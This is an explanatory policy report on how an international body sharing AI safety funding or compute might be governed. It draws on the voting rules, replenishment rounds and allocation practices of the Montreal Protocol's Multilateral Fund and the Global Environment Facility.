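# Governance structures for an international body allocating shared AI safety funding or compute

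## The bodies that run a treaty fund and the powers that amount to control

A treaty fund is a pool of money that several states pay into and spend under rules in an international agreement. The first to grow out of a treaty was the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, according to *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, a briefing for plastics treaty negotiators by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. It pays developing countries' costs of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Climate and biodiversity treaties later acquired funds too, and some researchers now propose a shared pool for artificial intelligence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches an "AI Safety Project" modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. The project would have its own engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to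 advanced AI models.

The money would mostly pay researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make them more reliable, and work out how to deploy them safely. Safety compute, computing power reserved for such research or testing, would let these researchers work on models big enough for the results to matter. Ho and colleagues note that safety is a public good, which everyone benefits from whether or not they pay for it, so states acting alone will probably spend too little on it.

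Suppose a dozen states sign a treaty to create such a pool. Three of them pay four-fifths of the money and supply nearly all the AI chips, which are in a data centre in one of the three. The other nine pay little but still have a stake in what the pool does, because an AI system that fails or is misused can do damage far from where it was built. They will care which risks the researchers study, whose languages and power grids the tests cover, and who sees the results. The three large contributors worry that the nine small ones could outvote them on how to spend the money.

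### Five bodies and two lines of command

The treaty body is the regular meeting of all states party to the treaty, usually officially called the conference or meeting of the parties. Because every party has a seat, it is poorly suited to comparing grant applications. A smaller body, the allocation board, does that work and decides who receives money or machine time from a particular fund. Among the environmental funds that the Environmental Investigation Agency compares, these boards have between 14 and 32 members.

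Many funds are part of a larger organisation whose governing body, the general council, has duties wider than any one fund. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who screen proposals and draft the papers that members vote on, so it often has more influence than its formal rank suggests. The trustee is the institution that legally holds the money and pays it out on instruction.

Trustees are less passive than the comparison implies. The World Bank is trustee of the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help developing countries cope with climate change. Under the terms annexed to a board paper by the Adaptation Fund (2023), the Bank legally owns what it holds in trust and transfers money only on the board's written direction. But if the board or the treaty's parties later make a decision about the Bank's functions, it does not bind the Bank unless the Bank has agreed to it.

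When an organisation houses a treaty fund, authority is divided between the organisation's general council and the fund's allocation board. The council looks after staff, premises and accounts. The board decides who gets what and reports to the treaty body. The organisation employs the secretariat's staff, but they work day to day for the board.

The Adaptation Fund is close to this pattern. According to *Adaptation Fund Board*, a page from the UN climate treaty's secretariat (UNFCCC), the fund's board manages it under the parties' authority. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate fund that serves several environmental treaties, supplies the board's staff under a memorandum between the parties and the GEF's council. The parties and the council must both consent to any change in this arrangement, and the board can only recommend one.

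### Why states split authority this way

Part of the reason is that a fund needs the capacity to sign contracts and some protection from lawsuits in national courts, and an established organisation already has both. The GEF relies on the World Bank's legal standing. The Green Climate Fund has no parent organisation, and the Environmental Investigation Agency reports that the fund has had to negotiate immunities country by country, which has delayed its work.

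Contributors also get audited accounts, familiar employment rules and a trustee they already deal with. They get a board that is small enough to reach decisions and somewhat insulated from the treaty body's other disputes.

The remaining parties get seats on the board and a reporting line to a meeting where each of them has a voice. How much they value these arrangements depends on how far they trust the host. The World Resources Institute's *Power, Responsibility, and Accountability*, on climate finance, reports that developing countries are wary of established institutions that they believe have served contributors' interests. It suggests that supporters of those institutions may have to accept stronger accountability to the treaty body to gain developing countries' trust.

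The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Rethinking governance in international climate finance* goes further and argues that climate finance is restitution, not aid, so recipient countries should control how it is allocated. That argument does not carry over easily to AI safety, where it is hard to say who would be compensating whom, and for what. The nine small payers in the example have a better claim based on their exposure to the risk, which is a good reason to give them a say in priorities but a weaker reason to give them a say in each grant.

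### A board with two masters

Political scientists call this arrangement delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent with more time or expertise, and accepts some risk that the agent will pursue its own goals. An allocation board inside a larger organisation has two principals, which increases that risk.

A board that answers to both a treaty body and a council can use each as an excuse to the other. It can tell the treaty body that grants are late because the council froze hiring, then tell the council that it needs more staff because the treaty body demanded faster grants. Both statements may be true, and neither principal is well placed to check them. The two principals can also paralyse the board if the treaty body orders a new programme and the council declines to staff it.

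The Adaptation Fund has a mild case of the second problem. Since 2019 it has served both the Kyoto Protocol, whose parties have authority over it, and the Paris Agreement, whose parties give it guidance. The board reviewed its rules of procedure that year but decided against a partial revision, because some provisions depended on later decisions about board membership by one or both groups of parties. The Adaptation Fund reports that negotiators postponed the membership question again in June 2023. The old rules stayed in force throughout, so the fund could keep operating while the revision stalled. But most of the same governments belong to both groups. A council and a treaty body with different members and different funders would have more to disagree about.

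### Six powers

"Control" of a fund is too vague a word to compare institutions with. It breaks down into six powers, and they are the test for every case that follows:

1. Setting the rules: who is eligible, for what kind of work, on what criteria.
2. Choosing and removing board members.
3. Determining income. In some funds members owe assessed contributions, which are payments under an agreed scale, and in others they give what they like. Many funds settle the total in a replenishment, a periodic round in which contributors fix how much the fund receives for the next few years.
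4. Approving allocations, which means saying yes or no to a particular project.
5. Releasing the money or the machine time. This is the bank transfer or the working login, and it can fail to happen after everyone has said yes.
6. Reversing decisions or replacing the board.

Holding one of these powers often gives little control if somebody else holds the next. Suppose the treaty body in the example adopts a rule that half of all grants must go to researchers in countries without a leading AI company. The parties plan for $200 million a year, so the rule appears to guarantee these researchers $100 million. But contributions are voluntary and only $40 million arrives, so the board follows the rule by giving them $20 million. If contributors also reserve $30 million of the $40 million for testing at their own institutes, and the rule covers only what is left, the researchers' share drops to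 $5 million without anyone breaking the rule or voting against it.

The Adaptation Fund provides an example of both steps. Its board set a target of raising $300 million a year. In the decision text in Gender Climate Tracker's *Matters relating to the Adaptation Fund*, the parties note "with concern" that the fund missed the target and stress the urgency of raising more. They could do little more than that, since much of the fund's income was voluntary.

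*Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (Graham and Serdaru, 2020) compares climate finance institutions and argues that earmarks, the conditions a donor attaches to its own contribution, substitute for weighted votes. Institutions tied to development banks give large contributors more votes. In the United Nations system, where norms of equality between states are strong, wealthy states instead pursued rules that permit earmarking. Earmarks let them steer money even when developing countries appear to have equal influence on the board, so counting seats is not enough to judge who controls these funds.

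By declaring a category of work ineligible, a treaty body can still keep the pool from supporting that work, even if contributors strongly want it to. But it cannot make anything happen through rules alone.

### "Under the authority of" and "under the guidance of"

Treaty drafters use two standard phrases to define the link between a treaty body and a fund's board. The board can be "under the authority of" the treaty body, which means it takes direction from that body, or "under the guidance of" it, which means the board must take account of the general policy the treaty body sets but otherwise runs its own affairs. The Environmental Investigation Agency prefers the first because, in its view, guidance gives less direct oversight and a higher risk that the fund will depart from the treaty's aims.

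The texts governing the Montreal fund and the GEF differ little on policy, the first of the six powers, although the Montreal fund is the standard example of authority and the GEF of guidance. The Montreal parties "decide on its overall policies", according to the clause that UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, publishes as *Article 10*. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) has the climate treaty's conference decide on policies, programme priorities and eligibility criteria, and requires the GEF's council to act in conformity with them.

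The two funds differ in the powers further down the list. According to the Multilateral Fund, the Montreal parties also set the fund's budget and each contributor's percentage, and they endorse the members of its Executive Committee, whose chair reports to them every year. At the GEF, groups of participating states appoint the council's members, and the council itself approves the work programme and directs the use of the money. The conference sends guidance and reads the GEF's reply. In a recent round, reprinted in UNFCCC (2026), it noted the GEF's report, including the responses to previous guidance, under a heading for further guidance. A formula suggests who holds the other five powers, but this needs to be checked against the rest of the text.

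### The basic voting terms

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects. A qualified majority is any threshold above a simple majority, such as two-thirds or four-fifths of the votes. A double majority requires two separate majorities, such as one of members and one of contributions, or one of contributors and one of recipients. A blocking coalition is a group of members just large enough to stop a decision.

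Most of the environmental funds try for consensus and allow a vote only when it fails. The Environmental Investigation Agency observes that votes are very rare but are an essential driver of consensus. The voting rule affects even decisions made without a vote, because a lone objector who would lose has a reason to settle, while a member with a blocking coalition has a reason to hold out.

### Machine time is harder to govern than money

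These arrangements all developed around money, which a board can leave unallocated for months without losing it, and which may earn interest in the meantime, but chip time is lost if nobody uses it. The GEF's council normally meets twice a year. If 1,000 AI chips sat idle between two such meetings while applicants waited for approval, the pool would lose about 4.4 million chip-hours, and the chips would be six months closer to obsolete. A compute board needs either to decide much faster or to let somebody else allocate chip time between its meetings, and whoever does that holds a good part of the fourth power.

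A party with no right to allocate the machines may still have custody of them, meaning physical and operational possession. The World Bank keeps the Adaptation Fund's money separate from its own, and the Bank's immunities cover that money. A data centre, by contrast, depends on a local electricity supply and local law, and its operator can shut out a user in minutes, regardless of what the board decided. With compute, the party hosting the machines tends to hold the fifth power unless the treaty carefully assigns it elsewhere.

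AI companies also control access, because researchers need models as well as chips. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can do some work, such as designing tests, through the ordinary interface a company offers to customers, but studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Developers will hesitate to share those, since a visiting researcher could copy them. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership of the project as one remedy. They also want membership to be broad in the long run, so that developers and governments around the world take up the results, but they don't say how a project would move from restricted to broad membership.

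## The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol commits its 198 parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. The treaty side holds most of the six powers in the protocol's Multilateral Fund, but not in the GEF, the usual alternative model.

### The bargain of 1990

The original protocol gave developing countries a grace period in which they could use more of the chemicals before cutting back. China and India stayed out anyway. Millions of their households were about to buy a first refrigerator, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the cheap way to cool it, and richer countries had caused nearly all the ozone damage so far. If the two countries had expanded production outside the treaty, they could have offset much of everyone else's cuts, so they were in a strong position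 to ask for money.

At their second meeting, in London in 1990, the parties tightened the schedules for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, added a dozen more to the list and created a fund to meet developing countries' costs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The interim budget for 1991–1993 was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. The United States had resisted a new fund but accepted one with a clause under which the arrangement does not prejudge how states deal with other environmental problems.

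The nine small payers in the AI example have much less to bargain with. If they stay outside the treaty, the three large contributors lose some legitimacy and some test sites, but they can still do the research. A small state would have more to bargain with if it hosted large data centres, or if AI developers could move there to escape rules elsewhere.

The fund pays incremental costs, which are what a country or factory spends to comply with the treaty beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator maker would have paid $2 million for a new production line, and a line that uses a permitted gas costs $2.4 million, the incremental cost is $400,000. Most of the fund's work now concerns two families of gases that replaced CFCs. Developing countries must phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still harm the ozone layer, by 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not harm the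 ozone layer but warm the climate strongly, and the parties agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce them.

### One funding cycle, from estimate to payment

The fund works in three-year cycles. Planning for the 2027–2029 cycle began in Nairobi in November 2025, when the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, to estimate how much the fund would need (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/6*). In May 2026, a task force of the panel estimated $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion.

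The parties' instructions strongly influenced that range. According to UNEP's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), they told the task force to use a compliance model, which counts what countries must spend to meet their legal targets. The task force therefore left out digital tools and the recovery and disposal of old refrigerants, though it considered both important. It also measured cuts from each country's legal baseline rather than its current use. Suppose a country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes must come down to 900 but already uses only 800. The baseline method still counts 100 tonnes of cuts to pay for, even though the country needs no further cuts to meet its target.

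The task force also had to apply the Executive Committee's cost rules for countries that use small amounts of the gases. Suely Carvalho, a co-chair of the panel, said that fixed costs and training would take up most of these countries' money and leave too little for anything else. The Committee's spending rules therefore affect the estimate that the parties use to work out the Committee's budget.

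Governments argued over these assumptions in Bangkok in July 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption and past spending. The United States complained of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the budget to match the needs the panel had identified. By the parties' November meeting in Kigali, the panel's range was slightly lower, at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report from the talks.

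The parties agreed on $695 million after negotiating into the early hours of the final Saturday. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, $360 million of this was new contributions and $335 million was unspent money carried over. The total was 57% of the panel's low estimate and 41% of its high estimate. The new contributions alone were less than a third of the low estimate.

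The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Australia and the United States said the last round had far exceeded developing countries' needs. The carry-over gives the contributors a decent argument, since the unspent money equals about a third of the 2024–2026 budget, which the parties agreed in 2023 and which was their largest ever at just under $1 billion. But a fund can also underspend because projects start late, in which case the need has only moved into the next cycle.

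After setting the total, the parties divide the new contributions among the developed countries, the only ones that owe anything. The treaty bases their shares on the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. Suppose the developed parties together carry 60% of the UN scale, and one of them carries 3%. Its share of the fund is 3/60, or 5%, so it owes $18 million of the $360 million, or $6 million a year. The real calculation also caps the largest contributor's share. A contributor may spend up to a fifth of what it owes on bilateral projects if the Executive Committee approves them, which leaves some room to steer money by earmarking it, the practice that Graham and Serdaru describe.

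The Executive Committee, which allocates the fund's money, then decides on projects at two meetings a year in Montreal. Four agencies submit most of the proposals: the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), the World Bank and UNEP. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a UNIDO press release, reports that the committee approved 43 of the agency's projects in 22 countries at a single meeting, for a total of $14 million, or an average of about $330,000 each. Committees can judge requests of that size largely by formula, because they have seen hundreds of similar ones.

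UNEP, as the fund's treasurer, collects the contributions and pays the agencies on the committee's decisions. It also employs the fund's staff and runs some of the projects. The committee decides which projects to pay for; if UNEP did, its other roles could create a conflict of interest. Larger national plans receive their money in instalments, and a country normally has to show that it has met its reduction targets before it receives the next one.

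The fund also has its own legal standing, independent of UNEP. In 1994 the parties gave it the legal capacity to sign contracts, own property and go to court, and it has immunities in Canada, where its secretariat works. This spares it much of the country-by-country negotiation that has delayed the Green Climate Fund.

### The Executive Committee

The committee has fourteen members, seven from developing and seven from developed countries. Each group chooses its own seven, and the meeting of the parties endorses them for a year at a time. The chair alternates between the groups.

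Members try to reach consensus first, and if they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of each group. If every member votes, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group. The developed countries provide all the money, but neither they nor the recipients can approve a project alone. The treaty applies the same rule to financial decisions by the parties as a whole.

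By most accounts the committee has never used its voting rule. The parties' record is better documented, because they nearly had to vote in July 2026, when the Eastern European group had two candidates for one seat on the Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches of the treaty. The parties had already failed to settle that committee's membership in 2025. UNEP reports that Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told delegates a vote would be the first time in the protocol's 40-year history that the parties could not find consensus. They held an extraordinary meeting that week and approved the members by acclamation.

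The dispute was still unresolved in November. Central Asian states wanted to change the name and composition of the Eastern European group, while other delegations replied that regional groups decide such things for themselves, according to EcoPortal. If groups fill the seats, disputes over group membership also affect who governs. An AI treaty that reserved seats for "leading AI states" would have this problem almost immediately, because a state's position can change within a year or two.

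### Results and the evidence for them

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Work on HFCs is at a much earlier stage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note, reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that the decline in developing countries began in 2023. The fund has approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, an average of $1.9 million each.

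Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, UNEP's deputy head, said in Kigali that these investments were contributing to avoiding more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, allAfrica reports. Dividing the investments by that tonnage gives about $2.20 a tonne, which would be very cheap, but the true cost is probably higher. "Contributing" allows for other causes, such as national bans and manufacturers' own plans to change gases, and companies often pay part of the cost themselves.

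The fund's contribution to this success is harder to measure than the 99.5% figure suggests. Nearly every developing country belongs to the treaty and can apply for money, so there is no comparable group that faced the same targets without help. Developed countries gave up the same chemicals at their own expense. Consultants evaluated the fund for the parties in 2012, four years before the Kigali Amendment, so their evaluation cannot show how well the HFC spending works. The more recent figures come from the treaty's own institutions, which have an interest in the fund's reputation.

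Still, outsiders can check part of what countries report by sampling the air. HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Scientists keep finding more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reports imply, and without these measurements nobody would know that the reports are incomplete. The parties' response in Kigali was mild. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged governments to share measurements and asked their scientific panel for more analysis.

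### Arrears and other weaknesses

The parties can assess contributions but cannot enforce payment. Russia and several other former Soviet states paid little or nothing for years. In Bangkok, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's paraphrase, the European Union said the treaty's financial article encourages developed countries to contribute, which is weaker than saying it requires them to.

Countries that break the chemical limits face more pressure than contributors in arrears. In 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had imposed that penalty. A recipient in breach can also lose access to later instalments from the fund. Contributors face no comparable penalty for arrears, and they receive no money from the fund that could be withheld.

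Late payment also threatens the treaty's administration, which has a separate trust fund. UNEP reports that if 75% of contributions arrive and the secretariat spends 85% of its budget, the fund's cash is projected to fall below the required reserve by 2031, and the secretariat could no longer serve the parties.

The habit of consensus can also cause delay. Scientists need more monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, to trace emissions such as HFC-23. EcoPortal reports that possible host countries worry about legal liability and control over their data. The Kigali meeting ended without a decision on hosting terms, even though the parties have built trust over decades and have long experience of dividing money. Terms for hosting a shared AI data centre would be harder to settle, since the machines are worth far more than monitoring equipment and the host could switch them off.

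### What ozone had and AI safety research lacks

The Executive Committee deals with a short list of chemicals that it can count in tonnes, so it can compare the cost per tonne of two factory conversions and reject the more expensive one. AI safety research has no such unit. A board could count papers published or models tested, but these counts measure activity, and a hundred easy tests may reduce risk less than one difficult test.

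Ozone negotiators also knew roughly what would replace the chemicals they were giving up, and engineers can price a factory's switch to a known substitute. A large part of AI safety research is a search for methods that work, so an expert panel could price the staff and machine time but not the result. The high end of the ozone panel's first estimate was only 37% above the low end, and governments still fought over it for months. An honest estimate for AI safety would have a much wider range, which would make it easier for contributors to pick a low figure.

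Incremental cost would also be hard to estimate. The ozone task force deducts 15% from its estimates for manufacturing because the fund does not pay for foreign-owned factories, and it kept that figure from earlier rounds because it lacked better data. An AI board would have to guess how much testing a company would have done anyway. If it guessed too low, the pool would pay for work the company already planned, so the company would have good reason to keep its plans vague.

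Independent checking is also harder for AI. A researcher who needs a model's weights has to ask the developer, whereas anyone with the right instruments can sample the air without a factory's permission.

A compute pool that overestimated demand also could not carry its unused chip time into the next cycle, whereas the parties in Kigali covered nearly half of the new budget with unspent money.

A small number of companies matter most in AI safety, as they did in ozone protection, and this helps. But chemical companies could profit from selling substitutes, which softened their opposition to the treaty. AI developers may gain customers from safer products, though they have no obvious replacement to sell if a safety test shows they should delay a model.

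### Who holds the six powers

| Power | Holder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The parties set overall policy; the Executive Committee writes the detailed cost rules | Developed and developing countries must both agree |
| Choosing and removing board members | Each group chooses seven; the parties endorse them every year | Groups may disagree about who belongs to them |
| Determining income | The parties fix the total and each share | Contributors must agree to the total and may not pay |
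| Approving allocations | The Executive Committee | The parties' policies and the three-year budget |
| Releasing the money | UNEP as treasurer, on the committee's decisions | The cash that has arrived |
| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | The parties, through their authority over the fund and the yearly endorsement | Their habit of acting only by consensus |

UNEP's governing body, the UN Environment Assembly, holds none of these powers, although UNEP supplies the staff and keeps the accounts. An AI treaty could likewise let an existing organisation house the pool without giving its general council control over grants.

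Control over income is the treaty side's least secure power. Developed countries cannot force a project through the Executive Committee, but every three years they can refuse to agree to a larger budget. In Kigali, some governments doubted the panel's estimates, and the agreed figure was far below those estimates.

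## The Global Environment Facility and its councils

The GEF serves six treaties, whereas the Multilateral Fund serves one. The six cover climate change, biodiversity, desertification, mercury, long-lived toxic chemicals and marine life in the high seas. The GEF Council runs the organisation and approves its grants, combining the jobs of a general council and an allocation board, and it divides one pot of money among all six treaties. If governments housed an AI safety pool in an organisation that already served other treaties, the arrangement would be similar.

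### The 1994 compromise

The GEF began in 1991 as a pilot programme of the World Bank, with UNEP and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) as partners. Members' votes at the Bank depend mostly on their shareholdings, which gives rich countries a majority. When governments negotiated the climate and biodiversity treaties, those countries offered the GEF as the fund for both. Developing countries wanted new funds controlled by the treaties' conferences of the parties, but they accepted the GEF as an interim fund on the understanding that it would change.

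Governments agreed on the changes in Geneva in March 1994. The GEF's founding document, the Instrument, opens membership to any UN member state and replaces the Bank's voting system with a double majority. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, any member can call for a formal vote, and a proposal passes only if its supporters make up at least 60% of participating states and have provided at least 60% of contributions. Neither the contributors nor the recipients can pass a proposal alone, and states that make up more than 40% of either total can block one.

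Voting weight counts all contributions since the pilot phase. A state that gave $100 million in each of eight rounds and then stopped paying would still have $800 million of voting weight, while a new member that contributed $300 million would have $300 million. In an AI fund, this rule would favour the founders for a long time, even if a later member came to supply most of the chips.

The Council has 32 seats: 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most members represent a constituency, a group of countries that share a seat. In a formal vote, a member casts a separate vote for each country in the group, and these votes can differ. Having more seats therefore helps developing countries in debate, but the result of a formal vote depends on the number of countries on each side and how much money they have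 contributed.

Under the Council's rules of procedure (GEF, 2024), a constituency's sitting member stays in office if its countries cannot agree on a successor. The same rule would have prevented the ozone treaty's emergency meeting over a disputed committee seat, but it also gives the incumbent's country a reason to block agreement.

The Assembly is above the Council and includes every participating state. It meets only once every four years. It reviews general policy and can amend the Instrument by consensus, but only if the Council has recommended the amendment.

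The GEF gave up the World Bank's voting system in 1994 but kept the Bank as trustee. The Bank pays out money as the Council directs, within the limits of the Bank's own articles and rules. It also provides administrative support for the GEF's secretariat and is one of the agencies that run projects. An amendment to the Instrument takes effect only after UNDP, UNEP and the Bank have all adopted it, so any one of them can block a change, even one the Assembly supports unanimously.

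### From a conference decision to a project

The Council must follow the climate and biodiversity conferences' decisions on "policies, program priorities and eligibility criteria", but several parties handle these decisions before anyone receives a grant.

The Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency is a fairly successful example. It trains officials in developing countries to measure and report their countries' emissions. The climate conference created it in Paris in 2015 and asked the GEF to support it. Because the parties had named a programme and a purpose, the Council had little room to reinterpret the request.

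Guidance is often vaguer than this. The climate conference's 2025 decision, reprinted in UNFCCC's *Guidance to the operating entities of the Financial Mechanism*, "encourages" ambitious pledges and "expresses concern" that climate work may receive less money. The GEF could note both points in its reply without changing what it does.

The guidance can be diluted a second time when the budget is set. The conference attaches no money to its guidance, and during the replenishment, contributors largely decide how much each field receives. The transparency initiative was well funded because contributors wanted better emissions reports. They first paid into a separate trust fund for it, and the GEF later set money aside for it in the main fund.

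The Council and the secretariat then write operating rules, which define what a grant can cover. After that, a government has to want the project and find an agency to run it. Guidance on biosafety stalled at this stage. The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the biodiversity treaty, covers the safe handling of genetically modified organisms, and the GEF's plans for 2022–2026 included a notional sum for it. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Financial mechanism* (2025), a decision by that treaty's conference, no eligible country submitted a proposal in the first half of the period. The conference asked the GEF to find out why. A likely reason is that a biosafety project uses up part of a country's fixed allocation for biodiversity, so it competes with national parks for money, whereas the transparency training was funded separately.

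When a government applies, the secretariat includes the project in a work programme, and the Council approves the programme as a package. The agency then works out the details. Council members receive the final project document and have four weeks to raise concerns before the GEF's chief executive endorses it and the agency gives final approval. A project can change a good deal between the outline and the final document, and the conference has no part in this stage.

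The UNFCCC records that the GEF was supporting 89 transparency projects in 87 countries by mid-2023, which is wide coverage for a programme less than eight years old. The number of projects does not measure whether the countries' emissions reports improved.

### The memorandum with the climate conference

A memorandum of understanding governs the relationship between the climate conference and the Council. A preparatory staff note, the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Elements for inclusion in arrangements between the Conference of the Parties* (1994), compared a memorandum with a binding agreement. It advised that a memorandum would be simpler and work just as well, unless the conference might need to take legal action. The conference chose the memorandum in 1996, so it has no obvious way to enforce its guidance in law.

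The note also set out a procedure, which the memorandum kept, for a party that believes a funded project breaks the conference's rules. The party complains to the conference, which examines whether the project fits the conference's policies, priorities and eligibility criteria. If the conference finds that it doesn't, it cannot cancel the project, but it can ask the Council for an explanation and "in due time" ask it to reconsider.

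The procedure is also slow because the conference normally meets once a year. If it asked for an explanation one November and for reconsideration the next, the agency could have spent much of the money by then.

Any four Council members who believe that a project is inconsistent with the Instrument or with GEF policies can demand that the Council review it. The chief executive then cannot endorse the project unless the Council finds it consistent. Four of the 32 members can therefore hold up a project, whereas the whole climate conference can only ask for it to be reconsidered.

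At COP29 in 2024, the climate conference decided to change how often it sends guidance. According to the UNFCCC, it will send guidance every year until the end of 2026, then after every other session. It will also send guidance after the session that precedes the final year of each replenishment period, and it can add guidance after other sessions. The change needed the Council's approval to take effect.

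The new guidance schedule fits the funding cycle better. The current replenishment period ends in June 2030, and the last session before its final year, in November 2028, falls in a regular guidance year. Guidance from that session can reach contributors as they begin to discuss the next round. Under the annual system, the conference often sent new requests just after contributors had settled the budget for the next four years.

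### Too much guidance

The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Focal Area Strategies* counted 301 items of guidance that the biodiversity conference sent to the GEF at its first ten meetings. An item was usually one paragraph or sub-paragraph of a decision. The average rose from about 20 items per meeting in the first five to 40 in the next five.

The number of programme priorities also grew, from 12 at the conference's first meeting to 29 by its tenth, according to the office's classification. They ranged from mountain ecosystems to cooperation between developing countries. With a limited budget, the Council has to choose among them, so by adding priorities the conference gave some of its power to the Council and its staff.

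The largest category, with 27 items, was about how the GEF processes projects and delivers money. Some guidance had become obsolete or repeated earlier decisions, and the conference approved a consolidated version only in 2010. The count covers only the guidance the conference sent, so it doesn't show how much of it had any effect.

Repeated requests do sometimes work. In 2022 the climate conference asked the GEF to use a wider range of agencies. It encouraged a round of new appointments in 2023 and urged wider use of agencies in 2024. By 2025, according to UNFCCC, a reform to add three agencies was under way. Three years may be acceptable for a change like that, but if a conference took as long to redirect AI safety research, the systems it was worried about might no longer be in use.

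### The country-allocation formula

In 2005 the Council adopted the Resource Allocation Framework, a formula that fixed in advance how much countries could receive for climate and biodiversity projects. The United States had pressed for a system that rewarded performance. The formula combined two scores. One estimated the environmental benefits a country could offer, based on factors such as its threatened species or emissions. The other rated the country's policies, institutions and record with earlier projects, and relied heavily on World Bank assessments. The basic calculation multiplied the performance score by the benefits score raised to the power of 0.8.

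Suppose country A has ten times the benefits score of country B, but B has twice the performance score. Ten to the power of 0.8 is about 6.3, and halving that gives A roughly 3.2 times as much money as B. If they shared $100 million, A would get $76 million and B $24 million, before any minimum or maximum amounts are applied.

Many developing countries thought the Council had overstepped its authority. The treaties leave priorities and eligibility to the conferences, and no conference had asked for a test of national institutions. Smaller countries also complained that they had to draw on a shared group allocation, while larger ones received individual amounts. The GEF Evaluation Office lists five items of biodiversity guidance on resource allocation, three from 2006 and two from 2008, and summarises their theme as avoiding the formula's negative effects on access to funding.

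The Council had a reasonable legal defence, because the Instrument lets it issue directives for project selection. With a formula, a government also knows how much funding it can plan for and doesn't have to compete for every grant. No country became ineligible, but eligibility does little for a country whose allocation is close to zero, so the critics were right that the formula affected more than procedure.

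A revised formula, the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources, replaced the framework in 2010. It gave every eligible country its own amount, adjusted slightly in favour of poorer countries. The evaluation office found that the biodiversity conference gave no guidance on resource allocation that year. The eighth replenishment, for 2022–2026, raised the minimum allocation for the least developed countries and small island states to $8 million. It also converted 8% of the allocation for the five largest recipients into a competitive pool. By 2025 the biodiversity conference was crediting the system with making funding more predictable.

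Developing countries therefore won much of what they had asked for, but the Council and the contributors still write the formula. The same problem could arise with safety compute. A council might score applicants on reasonable criteria, such as security practices and research record, and still give nearly all the compute to the three states with the leading laboratories. If a treaty reserves eligibility rules for the parties, it should also specify who approves the formula.

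### Replenishment and the result for 2026–2030

The GEF's money comes from voluntary pledges, which contributors negotiate every four years. The negotiators agree on a total, a list of policy recommendations, and programming directions, which divide the money among fields and describe what it should pay for. The Council then approves the package. By that point the money and the conditions are hard to separate, because a contributor that dislikes a change to the programme can reconsider its pledge.

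The treaty bodies have some influence. In February 2025 the biodiversity conference adopted a four-year framework of priorities as its main guidance for the ninth replenishment, and it asked the GEF to do more for Indigenous peoples. Contributors announced their first pledges in April 2026. GEF's *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility towards ambitious ninth replenishment* (2026) lists a significant increase in support for Indigenous peoples and local communities among the round's four priorities. The others were programmes that combine several environmental goals, the use of public money to attract private investors, and the involvement of whole governments and societies. The least developed countries and small island states were also to receive "robust" funding.

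The treaty bodies have much less influence over the amount of money. The Instrument calls for a procedure to determine each treaty's funding needs jointly with its conference, but the climate negotiators had made no progress on one by 1994. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's note said it was "not easy to put figures on needs". The biodiversity conference commissioned a full assessment for the ninth replenishment, but governments did not volunteer the money for it, so little of the work happened. The ozone treaty's parties at least have an expert estimate to compare with the contributors' offer.

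The treaties also compete for GEF funding. In November 2025, the climate conference worried that its field would get a smaller share of the ninth replenishment. Earlier that year, the biodiversity conference had encouraged the GEF to make its other fields, including climate change, contribute more to biodiversity goals. Many of the same governments took both positions, since most belong to both treaties. When the conferences' requests conflict, the contributors and the Council decide between them.

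The first pledges, in April, came to $3.9 billion. GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature* put the total at close to $4.4 billion by the October biodiversity conference in Yerevan, after pledges from Spain and Uzbekistan. On 17 November, BusinessGreen's *COP31* (2026) reported another $200 million for the GEF and its related funds. Denmark and South Korea contributed to the main fund, and the GEF now puts the total at more than $4.5 billion.

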